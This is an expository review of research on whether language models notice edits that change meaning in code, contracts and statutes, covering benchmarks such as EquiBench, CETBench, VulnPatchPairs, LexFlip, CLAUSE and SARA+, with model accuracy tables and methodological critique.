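The effect of an edit is less open to dispute in a computer program than in a contract clause, where a person must judge whether the answer changed and lawyers may disagree. The rules of the programming language determine what a program does, so anyone can run the original and edited versions on the same input and compare the outputs. For some edits, one can also prove that the outputs will match on every input.

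The function below, written in Python, counts how many prices in a list are under a limit.

```
def count_under(limit, prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price < limit:
            total = total + 1
    return total
```

Renaming "total" to "q" alters three of the six lines but has no effect on the output:

```
def count_under(limit, prices):
    q = 0
    for price in prices:
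        if price < limit:
            q = q + 1
    return q
```

Adding one character, which turns "less than" into "less than or equal", does have an effect:

```
def count_under(limit, prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price <= limit:
            total = total + 1
    return total
```

Given a limit of 10 and the prices 5, 10 and 12, the original and the renamed version return 1. The version with "<=" returns 2, because it also counts the 10. Renaming is safe for every input, because the computer still carries out the same steps. The change to "<=" matters only when some price equals the limit. If prices were always whole numbers and the limit always ended in 50 cents, the change would never affect the result. So even in code, whether an edit matters depends on which inputs the task allows.

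### What proofs and tests can settle

No program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program P and every input, whether P will eventually stop. Given P and an input, let A be a program that prints 0, and let B be a program that runs P on that input, discards the result and then prints 0. A and B are equivalent if P stops, but not if P runs forever, because B then never prints anything. A program that could always decide whether A and B are equivalent could therefore decide whether P stops. Proofs about particular pairs, such as the renaming above, are still possible.

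Tests are limited in a different way, because they cover only finitely many inputs. A single input that produces different outputs proves that two programs are not equivalent, but no number of matching outputs proves that they are. For example, the "<=" version would pass any set of tests in which no price equals the limit. When tests are used to label edits, the label "different" is therefore more reliable than the label "equivalent".

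### Judging whether two programs are equivalent

Ismailov and Asanova ran programs to score models, but they edited the English description of the exercise, not the code. Other researchers show a model two programs and ask whether they are equivalent. Calling equivalent programs different corresponds to an oversensitivity error, and calling different programs equivalent corresponds to excess invariance.

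In *EquiBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) collected 2,400 pairs in six categories, each with 200 equivalent and 200 non-equivalent pairs. The table shows how they obtained the equivalent pairs and how often the 17 models they tested were right.

| Category | Source of the equivalent pairs | Average model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A tool removes code that has no effect | 47.9% | 68.8% |
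| CUDA, for graphics processors | A compiler arranges one calculation in two ways | 52.4% | 62.3% |
| x86-64 assembly | An optimiser rewrites the code and proves the result equivalent | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Python, different algorithms | Two accepted solutions to a contest problem | 67.3% | 84.2% |
| Python, renamed variables | A tool renames the variables | 76.4% | 91.5% |
| Python, both changes | Different algorithms with renamed variables | 67.0% | 83.2% |

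Among the non-equivalent pairs, each C pair contains a program and a copy with code removed that had an effect. Each CUDA pair contains two unrelated calculations, and each assembly pair contains a program and a rewrite that failed a test. Each pair of Python algorithms contains an accepted solution and a rejected one. The prompts defined equivalence separately for each category. For example, the model had to ignore rounding errors in CUDA programs.

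Always giving the same answer would score 50%. The average model did no better than that on C and barely better on CUDA. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest overall, at 78.0%. Asking models to reason step by step hardly helped. o1-mini's score rose from 71.5% to 71.9%, and GPT-4o's fell from 65.0% to 62.5%.

On CUDA and assembly, the models were strongly biased towards answering "different". In CUDA, o3-mini recognised only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs but 90.5% of the non-equivalent ones, and o1-mini recognised 2.5% and 99.0% respectively. Li and colleagues attribute this bias to the extensive restructuring, which makes equivalent programs look unrelated.

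This bias doesn't show that the models were good at noticing changes in meaning, since the non-equivalent CUDA programs performed different calculations and were easy to tell apart. Li and colleagues also took a program that o3-mini had correctly judged equivalent to another and deleted one line, which made parallel threads wait for one another. Without that line, some threads could read data before others had finished writing it, but o3-mini still answered "equivalent" until it was given a hint about the deletion. It seems to have judged by how much of the code had changed, which leads to oversensitivity after large harmless rewrites and excess invariance after small harmful ones.

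A better test would use edits of similar size for both kinds of pair. Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, built such a test, called CETBench, from seven types of edit to Python programs, each with a harmless and a harmful form. For example, reversing an "if" condition and swapping its two branches keeps the program's behavior the same, but reversing only the condition can change it. They applied one to five edits to each pair and ran the contest's tests on the result. They kept harmless edits only if the program still passed, and harmful ones only if at least one test failed.

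The clearest results come from pairs that began as two copies of the same program.

| Model | Recognised harmless edits as equivalent | Recognised harmful edits as different |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.5% | 93.0% |

Nearly all of the small open-weight models' errors are excess invariance, since these models call two programs equivalent whenever the programs look alike. The newer models notice most harmful edits. GPT-5.1 rejects harmless edits about as often as it misses harmful ones, and more often than GPT-5-nano does.

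GPT-5.1 did much worse when the pair began as two correct solutions by different people. Before any edits, it recognised only about 54% of these pairs as equivalent. After harmful edits, it correctly answered "different" for 92.6%, but it had already given that answer for 49.6% of the same pairs when they were still equivalent, so only about 43 points of its score can be attributed to the edits. Oza and colleagues read the models' written reasoning on such pairs and found that the models often answered correctly for the wrong reason, citing the difference in algorithm and missing the planted error.

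Some of GPT-5.1's apparent errors may be defensible. The prompts left out the description of the contest problem, so the model couldn't know which inputs were allowed. If two solutions agree on every positive number but differ on a negative one, a careful reader without that description could reasonably call them different.

Oza and colleagues also used an equal mixture of edited and unedited pairs to train the three small models they tested. For copies of the same program, DeepSeek-Coder's recognition of harmful edits rose from 0% to 89.0%, while its recognition of harmless ones fell from 99.5% to 91.4%. The gains carried over to harder problems and to pairs in two programming languages, but these tests used the same seven types of edit as the training.

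Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, took human-written programs in C++, Java and Python and paired correct solutions with each other and with failed ones. When the two programs were in different languages, Mistral-7B called nearly every pair equivalent. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B more often made the opposite mistake, recognising 63% of equivalent pairs and 90% of non-equivalent ones. The best model, o4-mini, recognised 83% and 90%, about the same as when both programs were in one language. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model, and Li and colleagues' finding for CUDA and assembly doesn't hold for code in general.

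o4-mini made both kinds of error more often as the contest problems got harder. Between the easiest and the hardest level, the share of equivalent pairs it called equivalent fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, while the share of non-equivalent pairs it called equivalent rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. Greater caution about answering "equivalent" would, alone, have lowered both shares. After controlling for the correct answer, difficulty, length and language, Sun and colleagues found that o4-mini was still more likely to call two programs equivalent if their code looked alike.

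Many of o4-mini's errors were unstable. When Sun and colleagues asked it about each of 900 pairs three times, it gave inconsistent answers on 18% of them. They then gave 81 pairs that it had repeatedly got wrong to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both newer models got 19 right, and all three models missed 24. These figures don't show how often the newer models err in general, because Sun and colleagues chose pairs that were hard for o4-mini. Some of the labels were also wrong. Of the 72 failures they classified by cause, 17 were problems with the label. One likely source is that they counted a solution as failed if it ran out of time, even though a slow program can still produce the right output.

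### Rewriting a program without changing what it does

A model can also be tested on one program before and after a harmless edit, rather than asked to compare two programs. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) asked models to predict a Python program's output for a given input. They rewrote the programs in five ways and confirmed that each rewrite still passed its tests. The table gives the share of 479 contest programs whose output each model predicted correctly.

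| Version of the program | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| Variables renamed | 76.6% | 98.5% | 68.1% |
| Comparisons mirrored ("a < b" becomes "b > a") | 58.5% | 81.0% | 76.0% |
| "If" and "else" branches swapped | 50.7% | 78.3% | 71.4% |
| "For" loops turned into "while" loops | 49.1% | 72.4% | 55.3% |
| Last loop steps written out separately | 18.4% | 29.0% | 29.6% |

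Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models are fragile, with losses of up to 70 points. The largest losses probably arose because some edits could not be applied to every program, and the programs they didn't suit were counted as failures. For example, writing out the last steps of a loop requires a loop, and swapping branches requires an "else". When the researchers made the loop edit, all nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original score, however strong or weak they were, as would be expected if the edit suited only about 30% of the programs.

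Renaming has the opposite problem. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska created up to two edited variants of each program and counted the program as correct if a model got any variant right. A second variant gives a model another chance, which may be why eight of the nine models appeared to do better after renaming.

The figures still allow a cautious estimate for Gemini 3. GPT-5.2 answered correctly for 72.4% of all the programs in "while" form, so the edit was possible for at least that many. Gemini 3 answered correctly for only 55.3%. If both models received the same variants, Gemini 3 failed on at least 17% of the programs after this edit, though it had solved all of them in their original form. The same calculation gives at least 30% for renaming, but only 5% for mirrored comparisons and 7% for swapped branches. Gemini 3's oversensitivity to new names therefore looks real, but its 70-point loss on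 rewritten loops is mostly unexplained.

*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a broad evaluation of 26 models, found a smaller average decline of 14.1% under harmless edits. These edits included new names, inserted code with no effect and comments with plausible but wrong hints about the program's behaviour. The computer ignores comments, but a wrong hint could mislead a human programmer too.

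### Finding the same bug in disguise

A test can also combine the two kinds of edit by first adding a bug and then making edits that leave the program's behavior unchanged. *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (Haroon, Khan and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,307 Python and Java programs. The bugs were simple, such as a loop that runs one step too far or a plus sign replaced by a minus. A model received the program with a description of its purpose and had to name the faulty line. If it succeeded, Haroon and colleagues added misleading variable names, misleading comments or dead code, which never runs or has no effect, and asked the same model again. In the Java programs, they also reordered the functions. They tested ten models on 750,013 such tasks.

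The models missed 78% of the bugs they had previously found. On average, they still found 29.0% after edits that introduced misleading names, 25.6% after misleading comments and 20.4% after dead code. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a bug in a program that places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. After Haroon and colleagues changed two names and added a false comment, the model identified a different line as the bug.

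The 78% probably overstates the effect of the disguises. Most of the models found the bugs in well under half of the undisguised programs, so some of their successes may have been lucky. Haroon and colleagues retested only the successes, and a lucky answer is likely to be wrong the next time even if the program hasn't changed. The results for multiple disguises also suggest that chance played a part. In Python, success started at 100%, because only successes were retested, and fell to 42.9% with one edit and 29.3% with eight. If the disguises had caused most of the loss, the later edits might have done more damage, although a single distraction may sometimes be enough. Retesting each model on the undisguised programs would have shown how much of the loss was chance, as Hao and colleagues' retries did for renamed mathematics problems.

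The bug's position also mattered. Of the bugs the models located, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% were in the last. Moving a bug further down the file doesn't change what the program does, so here too the models were sensitive to something irrelevant.

### Vulnerable functions and their repairs

Programmers routinely make label-changing edits when they repair security flaws. A repair may add only one missing check, but it changes the function's correct label from vulnerable to not vulnerable. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, used such repairs to build VulnPatchPairs, a dataset of about 26,200 C functions from two open-source projects, the video software FFmpeg and the machine emulator Qemu. Half are vulnerable functions from an existing dataset, and the other half are the same functions after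 repair.

Six detectors, all small language models trained further on labelled code, were right 63% to 69% of the time on ordinary test data, where the safe functions are unrelated to the vulnerable ones. On the pairs, they were right 29% to 53% of the time, averaging 43%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

A detector that ignored every repair would score exactly 50%, because it would be right about one function in each pair. Let a be the share of pairs in which the detector gets both functions right, and b the share in which it gets both wrong. The remaining pairs contribute one correct answer each, so

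accuracy = a + (1 − a − b)/2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

Three of the detectors scored between 50% and 53%, which is consistent with excess invariance. CodeBERT scored 29.4%, so b exceeds a by 41 points. In at least 41% of the pairs, then, it reacted to the edit in the wrong direction, calling the vulnerable function safe and the repaired one vulnerable. Repairs often make a function longer by adding checks, and CodeBERT may have learned to associate length or checks with danger. It may also have reacted to differences in formatting, since Risse and Böhme copied the vulnerable functions from the old dataset but extracted the repaired ones from the projects themselves.

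Wrong labels explain only part of the failure. When Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable, they confirmed 68, found no vulnerability in 23 and could not decide on 9. If a function was already safe, its repair removed no vulnerability, and a perfect detector would lose half a point on that pair by calling both versions safe. At those rates, it would still score between 84% and 89%, depending on how many of the 9 undecided functions were vulnerable.

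Training on the pairs raised the detectors' average accuracy on new pairs to 60%, but learning to recognise repairs did not teach them to recognise vulnerable functions in general. They averaged only 56% on the ordinary test data, 10 points lower than detectors trained on ordinary data.

Risse and Böhme also disguised the code in ten ways that leave any vulnerability in place, such as renaming the function, reordering its parameters or inserting code that never runs. They then trained detectors on disguised code, hoping the detectors would learn to ignore irrelevant features. The table shows the average change in accuracy on the ordinary test data, compared with training and testing on undisguised code. It includes an eleventh disguise, which applies one of the ten at random to each function.

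| Training code | Test code | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | Disguised | −2.5 points |
| Disguised | Same disguise | −0.7 points |
| Disguised | Different disguise | −3.2 points |

Training on one disguise recovered most of the loss when the detectors were tested on the same disguise, but made their performance slightly worse on a different one. A second dataset showed the same pattern. The detectors had apparently learned to ignore one particular change rather than to look for what makes a function vulnerable. Training on a random mixture of nine disguises recovered part of the loss on the tenth. The disguise and repair experiments were separate, so they don't show whether learning to ignore disguises made the detectors worse at noticing repairs.

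All six detectors are tiny by current standards, so their failure is weak evidence about the best models of 2026. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 somewhat newer models with up to 34 billion parameters. Most still lost accuracy when vulnerable code was rewritten without changing its behaviour. Most handled abstracted code fairly well, which suggests that they did not depend on the exact words alone.

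In Gao and colleagues' evaluation, finding vulnerabilities was much harder for models than following what a program does. GPT-5 scored 97.8% at predicting the inputs or outputs of programs but 67.3% at detecting vulnerabilities. The best of the 26 models at detection, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 69.5%. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether a model can tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version. Risse and Böhme's six detectors did about as well on ordinary test data but couldn't make that distinction.

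## Contracts and legal clauses: noticing one changed word

Contracts have no test suite, so only a lawyer, or sometimes a court, can settle whether a changed word alters a clause's effect. Software can still help by comparing two versions of a clause and scoring how close they are in meaning, or by searching a whole contract for an altered clause without the original for comparison.

Companies need to compare the original with the rewrite when a program puts legal text into plain language. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's false account of the airline's bereavement fares. A simplified insurance policy that turned a duty into an option could also mislead customers, and having lawyers check every sentence would be expensive.

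### Scores that barely move when a duty becomes an option

*LEXFLIP* (Baral, 2026) tested 13 automatic ways of scoring a pair of sentences. The test set contains 373 French sentences from two Quebec statutes, one on car insurance and one on road safety. Baral used templates to edit each sentence once, in a way that should change its legal effect. More than half of the edits replace "doit" (must) with "peut" (may) or the reverse. Others delete a negation, multiply an amount by ten, or swap "before" and "after", "and" and "or", or the insurer and the insured. On average, an edited sentence shares 93% of its words with the original. Baral also filtered out edits that produced bad grammar, which could have given the change away.

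Let m(a, b) be a measure's score for two sentences. For an original sentence s, its edited version s′ and an unrelated sentence u from the same statutes, Baral defines

margin = [m(s, s) − m(s, s′)] / [m(s, s) − m(s, u)]

using the average of each score over the whole set. The margin is 0 if a measure ignores the edits, and 1 if it treats a reversed sentence like one on a different subject. The table shows six of the measures, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

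| Measure | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way NLI | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| Language model as judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Share of words in common | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| LaBSE, an embedding model | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore with CamemBERTv2 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 |

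Some measures compare the embeddings of two whole sentences. BERTScore compares embeddings word by word, matching each word with the closest one in the other sentence. The seven measures of these two types had margins between 0.022 and 0.039, which is worse than counting shared words. A likely reason is that "doit" and "peut" have similar embeddings, as opposites often do. All seven scored the identical sentence above the edited one every time, while two-way NLI did so 93.3% of the time. A test that only counted correct rankings would therefore have rated these seven above two-way NLI, even though their scores hardly change when the sentence is edited.

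Two-way NLI uses a model to score whether the original and edited sentences each follow from the other, and keeps the lower score. Checking both directions matters because "must" arguably implies "may", since a person who must do something is normally also allowed to do it, but "may" does not imply "must". Either direction alone had a margin below 0.48.

The judge, a DeepSeek model, rated each pair from 1 to 10. On average, it gave identical sentences 10.00, reversed ones 6.69 and unrelated ones 1.06. About one reversed sentence in seven received full marks. These high scores were partly due to the instructions to deduct one point per error, since a complete reversal can count as a single error. In a separate comparison of prompts, replacing the detailed instructions with a plain request raised the judge's margin from 0.421 to 0.687, about the same as two-way NLI.

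Under every prompt, though, the judge was harsher when "may" replaced "must" (4.72) than when "must" replaced "may" (8.02). Both edits change the legal meaning, and a reader who wrongly believes an option is compulsory has also been misled. Language models can react to these verbs. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports that models treat words such as "must" as a strong sign of obligation even where the context creates none. When weaker expressions replaced these words, the models often no longer identified an obligation in sentences that still imposed one.

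Swapping the insurer and the insured was the hardest change to detect, with an average margin of only 0.035 across all 13 measures. The margins sum to less than 0.46, so even two-way NLI probably had a much smaller margin on this swap than on the other edits. Few changes to an insurance policy matter more, but the set has only 14 examples of this one.

### Why the usual checks approve the wrong measures

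Developers have usually checked such measures with two easy cases. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) required a score of at least 99% for two identical sentences and at most 1% for two unrelated ones. Its unrelated pairs had few words in common, so a program could pass both checks by giving 100% when all the words matched and 0% when fewer than a quarter did. In these checks the wording and the meaning always change together, so a pass doesn't show which of them the measure responds to.

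The NLI model, which reacted most to Baral's edits, would also fail the check with identical sentences. On average, it gave only a 78% probability that a sentence followed from itself, and it reached 99% for just 1.3% of sentences. Every embedding measure and every version of BERTScore passed for every sentence, because identical sentences have identical embeddings.

Beauchemin and colleagues trained their own measure, also called JUDGEBERT, and report that it passed both checks on every pair after they added 594 identical and unrelated pairs to its training data. Without those examples, it failed both checks on every pair. Including such pairs in the test data also raised its correlation with the correct scores from 0.74 to 0.97. The same change raised BERTScore's correlation from 0.46 to 0.94, so the easy pairs explain much of the improvement. Baral did not test JUDGEBERT, so its response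 to a swapped verb is unknown.

Baral recommends adding LexFlip as a third check, but a program that gives 1 to identical texts and 0 to everything else could pass all three. It would have a perfect margin of 1 while rejecting every harmless simplification. Baral acknowledges that the test lacks the paraphrase baseline needed to rule out such a program. The NLI result is therefore in some doubt, because a model with low confidence that a sentence follows from itself may also give low scores to harmless rewordings. Baral adds that NLI training data contains many negations and similar contrasts, so the model may have detected the form of the edits rather than their legal effect.

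No lawyer rated the edits. Baral assumes that they change a clause's legal effect. That is a safe assumption for swaps between "must" and "may" but less so for swaps between "and" and "or", and Baral reports the "and"/"or" results separately.

NLI also has no label for a missing rule, a weakness that LexFlip can't reveal. *RegDivergence-101* (2026) compares requirements from different regulators, such as the US and European medicines agencies, and includes cases where one of them has no rule on the point. On these cases, NLI had an F1 of 0.025, where F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score between 0 and 1. A language model given a definition of "silent" scored 0.778. A simplified clause that drops an exception raises a similar problem, although checking entailment in both directions should catch some omissions.

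### Raters who disagree

Developers also judge a measure by its correlation with human ratings. To collect such ratings, Beauchemin and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 passages from Quebec insurance forms, and five law students rated how well each version kept the legal meaning. Keeping the legal meaning is a stricter standard than ordinary similarity. In Quebec law, for example, an "automobile" moves by mechanical force, while a "vehicle" can also be a bicycle.

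The students first decided whether a simplification was accurate (7 to 10), seemed imprecise (2 to 6) or was plainly wrong (1). They then deducted a point from the top of that band for each error, such as an omission or an invented fact. Pairs of students gave the same rating only 26% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.10. That version of alpha treats a 9 and a 10 as just as different as a 1 and a 10. Baral recalculated it with a version that accounts for the distance between ratings and got 0.33, which is still low.

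Much of the disagreement was about strictness. Three students' ratings averaged 7.61 and the other two students' averaged 4.34, and the ratings spanned at least six points for 63% of the clauses. The students saw each clause without the rest of the policy, so some may have assumed a helpful context and others may not have. Beauchemin and colleagues averaged the five ratings, which often produces a middling score that few students would have given.

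On average, each student's ratings had a correlation of 0.597 with the mean of the other four students' ratings. The difference in length between the original and the simplification had a slightly higher correlation, 0.641, while the best embedding, BERTScore or NLI measure reached only 0.482. Length works because omissions were the most common error, and a text with more omissions is usually shorter. But length hardly changes when "must" becomes "may", and the length measure had the lowest margin of all 13. A developer who chose a measure by its agreement with these raters could end up with one that can't detect a reversed duty. The language model judge had the highest correlation, 0.755, even though it scored reversed sentences leniently.

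### Similarity filters

The same problem affects robustness training that uses embedding similarity to choose which rewordings of a clause keep the original's label. Even a cut-off 95% of the way from "unrelated" to "identical" would admit the average reversed sentence in LexFlip on all seven embedding and BERTScore measures. A stricter cut-off might make things worse, because paraphrases usually change more words than swapping a verb does. Removing near-duplicates by similarity can also discard one of two clauses whose contrast shows how the verb affects the meaning.

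Embeddings are useful for finding clauses to compare, but high similarity doesn't prove that two clauses mean the same thing. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) looks for contradictions by first selecting, for each source sentence, up to five others with similar embeddings. An NLI model and GPT-4o then decide whether the sentences conflict. The similar embeddings of "must deliver" and "may deliver" help at the first stage, because contradictory sentences are usually about the same thing.

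### Finding an altered clause in a whole contract

A lawyer who has the previous draft can use comparison software to mark every changed word, and then only has to judge which changes matter. Without that draft, even people miss many changes. When Mantravadi and colleagues planted contradictions in documents for a fictional aerospace company, human reviewers detected them in only 43% of cases. Yet when annotators judged pairs of possibly contradictory statements, they agreed about 95% of the time. Finding the two passages seems to be harder than seeing that they conflict.

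*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) tests models on this harder task. Its benchmark, CLAUSE, has more than 7,500 altered contracts drawn from two existing collections, CUAD (about 510 commercial contracts) and ContractNLI (about 607 contracts, mostly non-disclosure agreements). The planted flaws fall into five types: ambiguity, omission, misused terms, bad structure and inconsistency. Each type has two forms, one that contradicts another part of the contract and one that conflicts with US law, giving ten categories.

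Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the edits in CLAUSE while playing roles such as a senior compliance officer. Some edits are small, such as changing "agree to act in good faith" to "agree to attempt to act in ...", but many rewrite several sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash then decided whether each edit created a strong contradiction, using the text of the relevant law to check legal contradictions. It was instructed to reject a contradiction that was "subtle, open to interpretation, or would require legal expertise to identify". CLAUSE should therefore contain few of the subtle flaws its creators set out to test.

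A legal expert confirmed that the categories were realistic, but the three people who checked individual edits were specialists in language technology. They approved 98.58% of their sample and almost always agreed. The sample size is unclear, because the paper describes it both as a quarter of the dataset and as 13,275 edits, which is more than half of the 23,955 in the final set.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the checks were too lenient. In a contract to promote a drug, a "Detail" is a face-to-face sales presentation, and presentations at conventions don't count. The edit changes the definition to include them. Another section requires the promoter to report its number of Details, and the validator classified the two sections as conflicting. But the reporting section only uses the defined term, so it still works with the wider definition. The edit may change how much the promoter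 earns, and a lawyer comparing drafts should object to it, but nobody could find a contradiction by reading those two sections of the new contract.

### A model that flagged almost everything

CLAUSE sets models three tasks: detect whether a contract contains any discrepancy, classify the discrepancy as internal or as a conflict with the law, and locate and explain each flaw. For the first task, it reports recall, the share of altered contracts that a model flagged, and precision, the share of flagged contracts that had been altered. It ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash first and describes that model's approach as high in recall and low in precision.

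Across the CUAD categories, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of about 92% and a precision of about 49%. Roughly half of the contracts were altered, so flagging contracts at random would give about the same precision. The table shows the results for one category, ambiguities that conflict with the law. Its third column gives how often a model flagged an unaltered contract, as implied by its accuracy, precision and recall.

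| Model | Altered contracts flagged | Unaltered contracts flagged (implied) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.8% | about 95% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.5% | about 74% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.4% | about 88% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.6% | about 82% | 32.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged nearly every contract and was no more likely to flag an altered one than an unaltered one. Its F1 score was 64 out of 100, while flagging every contract would have scored about 66. GPT-4o-mini flagged unaltered contracts far more often than altered ones. The planted flaws can't explain this, so the two sets of files probably differed in some other way.

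The models may also have been right to report discrepancies in some of the unaltered contracts. Under the prompt, they had to say whether the document contained "any" discrepancy, and real commercial contracts often do. The building contract in *GB Building Solutions*, for example, spells "practical completion" two ways, so "yes" would have been correct. It would be fairer to ask the models about a particular right or duty and check whether their answer changed with the clause.

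On the classification task, the models were right 47% to 64% of the time on CUAD, where guessing would score about 50%. The third task better measures whether they noticed the edits. A flaw counts as found if the passage the model flags shares at least one sentence with the altered one. With no example in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 42% to 69% of the planted flaws in CUAD, depending on the category, and at least three-quarters of the passages it flagged contained no planted flaw. Even the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time.

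Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that adding an example to the prompt helped models find more flaws but also produced more false alarms. Their detailed results show almost the opposite for GPT-4o-mini on CUAD. With the example, the model missed more flaws in all ten categories and raised fewer false alarms in eight.

### Newer models and unusual terms

The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and later tests on contracts measure somewhat different skills. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid one negotiated clause in each of three real contracts and asked models to pick its content from four options. The models were right 88% of the time, and practising lawyers 59%. When Arbel and Hoffman redrafted each contract to favour the other side but kept the questions and options the same, the models' accuracy fell to 60%. It was 68% when the models were given only the contract's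 title.

They describe the models as "excessively obstinate" on the redrafted contracts, but also take 60% as an estimate of the models' accuracy on unusual deals. Which reading is right depends on the answer key. If the original clause still counted as correct, the models kept their old answer 60% of the time even though the surrounding text now supported a different one. If the correct answer changed too, they followed the new text 60% of the time. Either way, the redrafting changed far more than one word.

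Arbel and Hoffman repeated the original test on 119 contracts, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, with six models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or commercial default, but only 59.8% when it reversed the default. All six missed the same five clauses, one of which let a licensee pass its rights to anyone without the licensor's consent. A language model decided which clauses were unusual, so the grouping is approximate.

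The models made these errors while guessing a hidden clause, not reading a visible one, so the errors are not excess invariance in the strict sense. They do show how strongly the models are biased toward standard terms. A model with this bias might treat an unusual "may" as a drafting error, much as the reasoning models in Jang and colleagues' study "corrected" the infertile rabbits, but Arbel and Hoffman did not test this.

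A changed word can also take effect through another clause, as in the definition of "Detail". In *COMPACT*, Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a company's conduct complied with several connected clauses, broke them or fell outside them. Models without special training were right 34% to 57% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Training on similar cases raised accuracy by 22 to 43 percentage points. The study didn't alter the clauses, so it doesn't show whether the trained models would notice an edit.

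*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes an open model for Japanese law that was trained on contract clauses with planted flaws. Each flaw was one of 26 one-sided terms, such as unlimited liability for one party, inserted into one of 322 sound clauses from Japanese government model contracts. Contract review remained the model's weakest skill. On contracts not used in training, it raised 24% of the points on an expert checklist, about half as many as Claude Opus, and it did worst on clauses that disadvantaged the client.

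## Statutes and case facts: following a changed rule

A contract is usually new to a model, but a statute may have appeared many times in its training data, often in a version that the legislature has since amended. A model that answers from memory can apply the old rule even when the prompt contains the new one. To test whether a model applies the statute in the prompt, a tester gives it the statute, the facts of a case and a question, such as whether Alice owes $14,000 in tax. The tester can change either the rule or the facts.

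In 2014 Thailand's Supreme Court refused a woman's claim to a lump sum from the social security fund after her insured sister died without a spouse, children or parents. The law then in force listed the heirs who could receive the money, and siblings were not among them. A 2015 amendment added siblings and grandparents. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) shows a model's answers when it is given the same facts with each version of the law. The model correctly rejected the claim under the old text and correctly accepted it under the new one.

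They ran the same comparison with 13 open-weight models on 759 items from court decisions that applied laws since amended, and sorted the amendments by whether they changed the rule or only the wording. One amendment to the divorce rules replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" and did not change the equal division of property. An amendment to the Bankruptcy Act did change the rule, though the edit looks just as minor. The old text protected good-faith buyers from "the two preceding sections", 114 and 115, while the new text protects them only from section 115.

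The researchers graded answers from 0 to 10 against the court's decision. When the rule had changed, answers based on the current text scored 0.45 points lower than answers based on the text in force at the time. When only the wording had changed, they scored no lower. On average, the models reacted to the right edits, though an unchanged average can hide flips in both directions. Across all amended items, reading the current text reduced agreement with the court's verdict by only 1.6 percentage points. Either most amendments altered the reasoning without reversing the outcome, or the models often reached the old verdict despite the new text.

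### Tax rules with altered numbers

SARA, a 2020 dataset about US federal tax, lets a computer determine how an edit changes the answer, because its creators translated the rules and cases into Prolog by hand. In this programming language, the programmer states facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows. For example, if someone changes a tax rate in the program, running it again gives the new correct answer.

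In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) built SARA+ by having GPT-5.2 alter numbers in the rules, the cases or both, and make the same change in the text and the program. The numbers in the cases changed by up to 30%. The researchers checked the new rules and some of the new cases by hand. For a separate set of 172 questions that need no arithmetic, such as whether somebody counts as a dependent, GPT-5.2 only paraphrased the case.

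Models answered in two ways. In the direct method, they read the statute, the case and a statement, and decided whether the statement was true. The prompt included an instruction to treat the supplied statute as controlling "even if it differs from your own knowledge". In the solver method, the model translated only the case into Prolog. It might record that Alice received an income of 50,000 in 2017. A Prolog solver then applied the hand-coded rules.

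The table shows accuracy on 100 yes-or-no questions that need arithmetic, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Model and method | Original | Cases changed | Rules changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 98% | 85% | 85% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, direct | 99% | 86% | 84% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4, direct | 95% | 83% | 84% | 85% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 80% | 80% | 81% | 80% |
| GPT-5, solver | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
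| Gemini 3 Pro, solver | 98% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| GPT-4o, solver | 92% | 95% | 91% | 80% |

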